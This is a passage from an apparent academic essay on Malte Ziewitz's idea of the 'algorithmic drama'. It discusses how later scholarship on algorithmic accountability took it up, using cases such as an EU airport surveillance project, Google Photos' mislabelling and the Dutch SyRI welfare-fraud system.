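- How often do people with her score fail to repay, and does this differ between groups?

A researcher with a sensitizing concept would leave the boundary open and start from the clerk's remark:

- Who else at the bank talks about "the algorithm", and who calls the same thing a model or a policy?
- What does the clerk avoid having to explain by mentioning it?
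- Can anyone overrule the score, and for which customers do they do so?
- Who decided what a bad borrower is and where to put the cutoff?
- What does the applicant do next, and what does she think the algorithm wants from her?

The first list is more helpful to an applicant who suspects a mistake, but a definition can also exclude something important. Kitchin points out that access to a credit rating agency's system might reveal the formula without revealing the choices behind it. Dourish starts from the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth's equation "algorithms + data structures = programs" and asks what scholars miss when they study only the algorithm. Data structures, the ways programs organise information, mattered a great deal in Poon's history because credit bureaus kept such different records that Fair, Isaac could not build a single PreScore system for all of them. A researcher who had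 defined the algorithm as the credit formula might never have looked at those records.

### The articles in the special issue

The contributors to the special issue each deal with the figure in their own way. Besides Daniel Neyland's study of an airport surveillance system, Ziewitz introduces four articles:

- Introna studies Turnitin, software that checks student work for plagiarism. He uses Michel Foucault's idea of governmentality to show how students and tutors come to police themselves as authors of original writing.
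- Kate Crawford draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, for whom conflict between legitimate opponents is a permanent part of democracy. Crawford looks beyond the single algorithm to the places where people design, use, dispute and resist algorithms.
- Mike Ananny replaces the algorithm with the "networked information algorithm", a combination of code, human practices and norms within institutions. He locates its ethics in how it brings publics together, judges which things are similar and organises time.
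- Tal Zarsky doubts common claims that credit ranking algorithms are flawed and discriminatory. He examines the tensions in these claims and proposes judging the rankings by efficiency and fairness, with particular attention to personal autonomy.

Introna, Crawford and Ananny all study something larger than the algorithm. Zarsky, at least in Ziewitz's summary, keeps a fairly ordinary idea of a credit ranking algorithm and argues about the algorithm's merits. His article suggests that scholars can usefully debate algorithms without first questioning the category.

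### A walk through Oxford

In *A not quite random walk* (2017), Ziewitz tried out his approach by walking around Oxford with a friend, without a map or GPS, using simple rules to choose their way at each intersection. He modelled the exercise on the "tutorial cases" of Harold Garfinkel, the founder of ethnomethodology, which studies the everyday methods people use to make their actions orderly and understandable to one another. Ziewitz writes that the walkers developed the algorithm "on the spot", whereas Lee and Björklund Larsen, in *How should we theorize algorithms?* (2019), report that the two friends drew up strict rules beforehand. The accounts may be compatible, since the walkers also changed the rules along the way.

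The rules were hard to follow. According to Lee and Björklund Larsen, the friends were soon debating which way the algorithm wanted them to go. American ethnomethodologists gave the article a prize. Their announcement, ASA EMCA's *2020 EMCA Best Paper Award* (2020), adds that seemingly neutral rules led to ethical dilemmas. The rules also relieved the friends of the need to discuss what each of them wanted, but took away their opportunity to do so. A bank clerk who blames the algorithm for a refusal may feel a similar relief.

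Ziewitz reports three findings. First, the walkers kept respecifying both the rules and their observations. A walker with a rule about intersections, for example, may have to decide whether an alley creates one, and the answer changes both the rule and how the walker sees the street. Second, he found that the procedure was "sticky", which fits the prize committee's remark that the walkers modified the rules to keep them workable. They could presumably have gone wherever they liked instead. Third, the walkers invoked the algorithm selectively, so it was an intelligible object at some moments and not at others. This finding bears most directly on the essay, because it shows people using the figure of the algorithm when they need it.

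The exercise was very small, and Ziewitz was both researcher and walker. Kitchin, who discusses a version from 2011, warns that researchers who study themselves find it hard to gain critical distance and may behave differently because they are observing themselves. He adds that scholars usually want to understand algorithms with real effects on people's lives. The friends made their own rules, so they had no secrecy to overcome, and little depended on where they ended up.

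A computer also can't stop at a corner to debate what a rule means. Knuth requires every step of an algorithm to be precise, so the walkers' rules hardly qualified as one. The walk is better evidence about the people around a program, such as Fair, Isaac's home coders, who had to interpret untidy records before any calculation could begin. A larger experiment could give strangers rules written by somebody else, forbid half of them to change the rules, and have independent observers record when each group mentioned the algorithm.

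### What algorithms are built to do

Lee and Björklund Larsen compare studying an algorithm's design to looking under the hood of a car. They place the Oxford walk at the opposite extreme, with research that stays above the hood and examines how people interpret algorithms in practice. Such research doesn't assume that an algorithm's politics are built into it, but Lee and Björklund Larsen ask whether it may leave out what algorithms "are actually constructed to do". In the loan example, a researcher could describe every conversation at the bank and still miss a formula that penalised applicants from one neighbourhood.

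Lee and Björklund Larsen themselves suggest a possible reply, a middle road that examines both how an algorithm functions and how it relates to human practice. Christin (2020), in *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, similarly argues that ethnographers can include algorithms directly in their research, for example by studying what changes when software, people and institutions interact. Poon had already done this in 2007 by connecting the design of PreScore to the people who received credit card offers. Since Ziewitz's essay relies on Poon, the objection applies more to the walk than to the essay. Critics of the middle road say it neglects power and the struggles of weaker groups.

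A case that Lee and Björklund Larsen mention shows why both kinds of knowledge matter. Philip Roscoe studied an algorithm that helps decide who receives a kidney transplant in the UK. Hospital staff can game it to help a patient they consider worthy, but they also use it to avoid painful decisions about life and death. To learn who misses out on a kidney when staff game the algorithm, a researcher has to know whom it would otherwise have chosen.

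## How later work on accountability has used the essay

"Accountability" has two meanings in the research that followed the special issue. In the ordinary meaning, somebody has to answer to somebody else. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, starts from a definition by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament or a group of angry customers.

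The other meaning comes from Garfinkel's ethnomethodology, and scholars often mark it with a hyphen, as "account-able". People act in ways that others in the same setting can observe and describe, and understanding an action takes the same skills as taking part in it. Suppose an airport guard notices an unattended suitcase, looks around for its owner and reaches for the radio. A colleague can see what the guard is doing and why, so the action is account-able. If the guard walks past the suitcase and a manager demands an explanation the next day, the guard is accountable in Bovens's sense. Anderson and Sharrock, whom Ziewitz follows on ethics, wrote of the "accountable use" of practices in a sense close to the hyphenated one.

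A system can have one kind of accountability without the other. For example, security staff may understand every alert on their screens while passengers have nobody to complain to.

### An "ethical" surveillance system

Neyland (2016), in the special issue article *Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System*, tried to connect the two. It describes a project, with €2.8 million from the European Union, to develop video surveillance for a state railway and a company with two city airports. The project promised to show security staff less footage and delete most of what the cameras recorded (perhaps 95%), without developing new algorithms. Neyland studied how the engineers and operators made the system work, then reported to an ethics board.

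The system looked for people entering forbidden areas, people moving in the wrong direction, and abandoned luggage. To detect abandoned luggage, the software first drew a single box around a person and a bag. It sent an alert if the box split in two, one part stopped moving, and the parts stayed a set distance apart (say, 2 or 10 metres) for a set time (10 or 60 seconds). Operators received a line of text instead of a bank of monitors. They could click on it to watch a few seconds of video, then mark the event as relevant or irrelevant.

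The operators and their managers objected that they could not tell from a picture of a lone suitcase who had left it or where that person had gone. The computer scientists therefore added a tool that searched footage from other cameras, before and after the alert, for the same person, using popular walking routes and the person's size and speed. This gave operators more footage than originally planned. To limit the data kept, the team also planned to delete everything irrelevant every 24 hours, a period that Neyland took from Italian data protection principles.

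These negotiations concerned account-ability. An alert had to make sense to operators as part of securing an airport, and the team had to be able to present each design choice as a way of meeting the ethical aims.

The ethics board provided the ordinary kind of accountability. It consisted of a Member of the European Parliament, representatives of two national data protection authorities, two academics who worked on privacy and two members of civil liberties groups. At the first of three meetings, the data protection officers asked whether the system needed more prior data than before, whether it profiled people, and how long it would go on recognising a tagged suspect. None of the questions Neyland quotes required reading the code. In response to the officers, the computer scientists made sure nobody could load a person's measurements in advance and that the system deleted its descriptions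 of people along with the video.

The system was hard to report on because it kept changing. It classified glare from shiny airport floors as abandoned luggage, so the programmers had to keep developing software that they had promised only to reuse. The board then had to consider how much an algorithm could change before it counted as new. At one stage the components could not communicate, partly because one partner was using obsolete protocols. The team exchanged 114 emails and held four long conference calls about this in one month. In tests, the deletion system often left some files behind. A later article, Neyland's *Something and Nothing*, is about deletion.

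One data protection officer asked how Neyland, whose work the project funded, could remain impartial. Neyland responded with what he calls "distributed witnessing". He brought as much as possible before the board, including the computer scientists, the operators' views and the system's deletion logs, so that its members did not depend on a single witness.

By Bovens's definition, the board was a weak forum. It could publish its questions, but Neyland mentions no penalty it could impose for poor answers. The passengers whose movements the cameras tracked had no seat on the board, although the civil liberties groups could speak for their interests.

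Neyland opens with an "alluring and compelling drama" much like the one Ziewitz describes. Neyland does not cite Ziewitz's essay in the accepted manuscript, but thanks the organisers of the 2013 conference and the editors. The two versions of the drama probably came from the same conversations.

### What citing works take from the essay

The philosophy index PhilArchive lists 35 citations of the essay but doesn't date the count. This is a minimum, because most of the essay's likely readers work outside philosophy. The count is also a poor measure of influence, since scholars cite the essay for very different reasons.

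In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* (2018), Seaver credits Ziewitz with the term "algorithmic drama" and adds a role for critics, who appear as defenders of humanity and speak up for whatever computers supposedly lack, such as passion, openness to chance or a sense of context. Seaver thinks anthropologists should refuse this role and look for the people inside the systems instead, because the role accepts the opposition between humans and algorithms that anthropologists ought to be examining.

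One of these people is Brad, who worked on automatic playlists at a music recommendation company that Seaver calls Whisper. To find out whether a new setting worked, Brad listened to the results. If he liked them, he asked a teammate to listen, then the whole team and its product manager. The setting then went to the rest of the company and small groups of users, and finally to everyone. If the test users listened less, the manager could withdraw the change. Seaver concludes from cases like this that "there is no such thing as an algorithmic decision", only ways of seeing decisions as algorithmic.

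Seaver's other, more troubling case began in June 2015, when the programmer Jacky Alciné discovered that Google Photos had labelled a picture of him and a friend, who are both African American, as containing gorillas. A Google manager contacted Alciné within hours, and the label was gone by the next day. A story about an autonomous algorithm can't explain this change, because it leaves out the people who built and tested the software and those who decided what would count as a repair. Seaver notes that, according to a later report in *Wired*, the engineers had simply blocked the system from labelling most nonhuman primates.

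The case supports Seaver's advice more than it supports the slogan. People chose the training pictures, the tests and the crude repair, but nobody decided to give this photograph that mistaken label.

Jaton and Vinck (2022), in *Politicizing algorithms by other means*, use the drama to diagnose a political problem. They add regulation to the loop between opacity and power. In their account, people demand regulation, it fails because algorithms are opaque, and the failure makes algorithms seem even more powerful. They attribute the step from opacity to power to Pasquale, whereas Ziewitz gave no source for the loop. They believe that machine learning has made the drama "more dramatic than ever". They support this with recent publications and policy documents rather than any measure of opacity, and the 2026 research on readable neurons suggests that opacity does not simply keep rising.

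Their solution draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who used "political" to describe different moments in the development of an issue. A new thing disrupts common life, a worried public forms, opponents confront one another, officials set up procedures, and eventually everyone takes the arrangement for granted. An issue can skip moments or return to earlier ones. The shape of the sea walls around New Orleans, for example, was a matter for engineers until Hurricane Katrina made it a public controversy.

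Jaton and Vinck argue that the debate about algorithms has moved from public worry to procedures, such as ethics guidelines, without a real confrontation in between. They blame the textbook idea of an algorithm as a computerised method for solving problems, which gives people very little to take sides on. Historians could show where this idea came from, and ethnographers could show what particular algorithms are made of, so that the public would have something definite to dispute. Ziewitz also recommends close study, but mainly to help scholars question their own assumptions.

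Poechhacker (2024), in *Democratic Algorithms*, cites the essay for the much narrower point that social scientists have not settled what to study when they study algorithms. From early 2016, Poechhacker worked inside a German public broadcaster that was building a video website with automatic recommendations. The broadcaster had a legal duty to offer a broad range of political, social and cultural information, but recommendation software usually picks items that resemble one another. Staff dealt with the recommender as a technique from computer science, as part of the organisation, and as a legal and ethical problem. To build anything, they had to reconcile these three versions.

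The book resembles Ziewitz's essay in other ways, but Poechhacker quotes the "drama" from Neyland and takes sensitizing concepts directly from Blumer. A reader who doesn't check the citations could easily overestimate how much the book draws on Ziewitz. The drama seems to be the part of the essay that later writers take up most, since Seaver begins an argument with it, as do Jaton and Vinck.

### Similar conclusions by other routes

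Several well-known writers on algorithmic accountability agree with much of the essay without visibly depending on it. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limitations of transparency. For example, disclosure may achieve nothing if an organisation is powerful enough to ignore public shame, and an organisation can hide what matters by releasing too many documents. Even complete code and data would show an adaptive system only at one moment. They recommend looking across a system, at the relations between its people and technology, instead of inside it. Both wrote articles for the special issue, and they build on those articles here.

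In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) ask who would examine an algorithm after its owner disclosed it. The British government let anyone inspect its 2050 Calculator, a model of energy use and emissions. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, and felt that openness had made people less inclined to challenge the results. This is only the developers' impression, but it suggests that publishing code can increase trust without attracting scrutiny.

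Expert reviewers have limits too. The US Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed the British pensions model Pensim2, was well qualified because it used a similar kind of model itself, but for the same reason it was unlikely to question the whole approach. One of Pensim2's own developers admitted to having "no idea" how some of its parameters had been developed. Kemper and Kolkman conclude that accountability requires an informed and critical audience. Their reference list does not include Ziewitz.

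Johnson, whose notes do not cite the essay either, describes accountability as a social practice that people can build up over time. When a citizens' group demands an explanation that a company doesn't believe it owes, the demand can help create the expectation that companies should explain themselves. Johnson considers algorithmic accountability unfinished because people have not yet agreed on who should answer, to whom and by what standards.

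Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, reviewed 242 English-language articles published between 2008 and 2018. Wieringa also uses Bovens's definition and treats accountability as spread across many actors and every stage of a system's life. For instance, a designer may have to explain the choice of data before launch, and an agency may have to explain years later how it used the results.

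Most of these writers draw on STS, as Ziewitz does, so their agreement with him is weaker confirmation than it looks. They also ask who has the standing, skill and power to question the people around an algorithm. Ziewitz's essay helps a researcher find those people but mostly leaves that question out.

### SyRI: who had to answer

The Dutch government used System Risk Indication (SyRI) from 2015 to 2019 to look for welfare fraud. SyRI could combine records on work, taxes, debts, property, education, health insurance and many other subjects, and it produced a list of people for officials to investigate. Municipalities used it only in what the State called "problem neighbourhoods", which had high rates of poverty, crime and welfare claims.

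Ziewitz's approach to SyRI would begin with the many people and institutions around it, whereas someone following the algorithmic drama would ask what the system did and how it worked.

| Who asked | Who had to answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Data Protection Authority and the Council of State | The government, which proposed the rules for SyRI | Both gave critical advice, and the government resolved only some of the problems |
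| Both houses of parliament, at first | The government | They passed the rules without a debate |
| A coalition of civil society groups and individuals | The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment | It released some documents but withheld important ones, such as audit reports |
| Residents and councillors in Rotterdam | The city's leaders | The mayor announced in July 2019 that the local project would end |
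| A court | The State | On 5 February 2020 the judges ruled that the SyRI rules violated the right to privacy and were not binding |

The court stopped SyRI without anyone having to open its code. The State called it "a simple decision tree" but kept the risk model secret, arguing that disclosure would undermine the fight against fraud. The judges could not check how the tree was made or whether anyone had validated it, and they counted this against the State. In the algorithmic drama Ziewitz describes, inquiry gets stuck when an algorithm is inscrutable, whereas the court treated SyRI's inscrutability as something the State had failed to justify.

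Secrecy still limited what the case could establish. The court reviewed the legislation, not the software, so its judgment could not show whether SyRI had wrongly singled out particular people. A resident who suspected a discriminatory score would have needed access to the risk model, or at least an independent test of it, to check.

SyRI also shows that an opaque system can be ineffective and still intrude on people's private lives. In Eindhoven, the project team had to work around it for half of the investigation and did not use it for the other half. Capelle aan den IJssel reported that SyRI had revealed nothing new and that officials had pursued none of its leads.

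The case does not fit Ziewitz's description of public debate very well. He worries about language that exaggerates the importance of algorithms, but the Dutch parliament failed to examine SyRI because politicians saw it as a dull administrative tool. The coalition had to make SyRI seem important. It sued in March 2018 and included two prominent writers, Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari, as claimants, partly so that they could discuss the case on television. Members of parliament then began to ask the questions they had not asked earlier. This supports Ziewitz's view that it is worth studying what people do with the figure of the algorithm, and suggests that some drama can be useful. It is also a counterexample to Jaton and Vinck, since a confrontation with clear opponents took place.

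The essay could have helped an investigator map these relationships. To find SyRI unlawful, however, the judges needed a standard from outside the essay, the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights.

### Does responsibility dissolve too?

Seaver ends by hoping that anthropology will bring about the "dissolution" of algorithms, but a critic may fear that responsibility will dissolve with them. If a refused loan is the work of coders, analysts, managers, old records and a clerk, each person involved can blame the others. Companies might welcome the idea that their algorithm is not a single thing. Philosophers had already described a "responsibility gap" in AI, which supposedly arises because people cannot fairly be held responsible for software whose behaviour they don't understand.

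The best reply is that the algorithm could never answer for anything. Johnson points out that it cannot have obligations, respond to questioning or face consequences, whereas designers and users can. She compares algorithms to a bridge that collapsed because a beam failed. Investigators ask whether the manufacturer made a faulty beam, the designers specified the wrong dimensions, the builders installed it badly, or somebody allowed too much weight on the bridge. The involvement of many people doesn't excuse any of them, because each had a different job to do properly. On this view, taking the algorithm apart removes a scapegoat. The Dutch State had to answer for SyRI in court even though nobody outside knew exactly how the software worked.

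However, the bridge comparison depends on engineering standards that already exist. Johnson finds that algorithm designers have few agreed public norms for choosing data or deciding when a model is accurate enough. Without them, an investigator may be able to name everyone involved but not say who failed. This makes the Google Photos error hard to judge. Seaver can show that people made the system, but assigning blame also requires a view of what they should have tested before release.

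The essay therefore answers only part of the objection. It directs attention to people and institutions that can explain themselves, but laws and professional standards have to establish what each of them is obliged to do. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors who followed Ziewitz's essay would ask who chose the tests and who must act on a bad result, as well as how the model performed.
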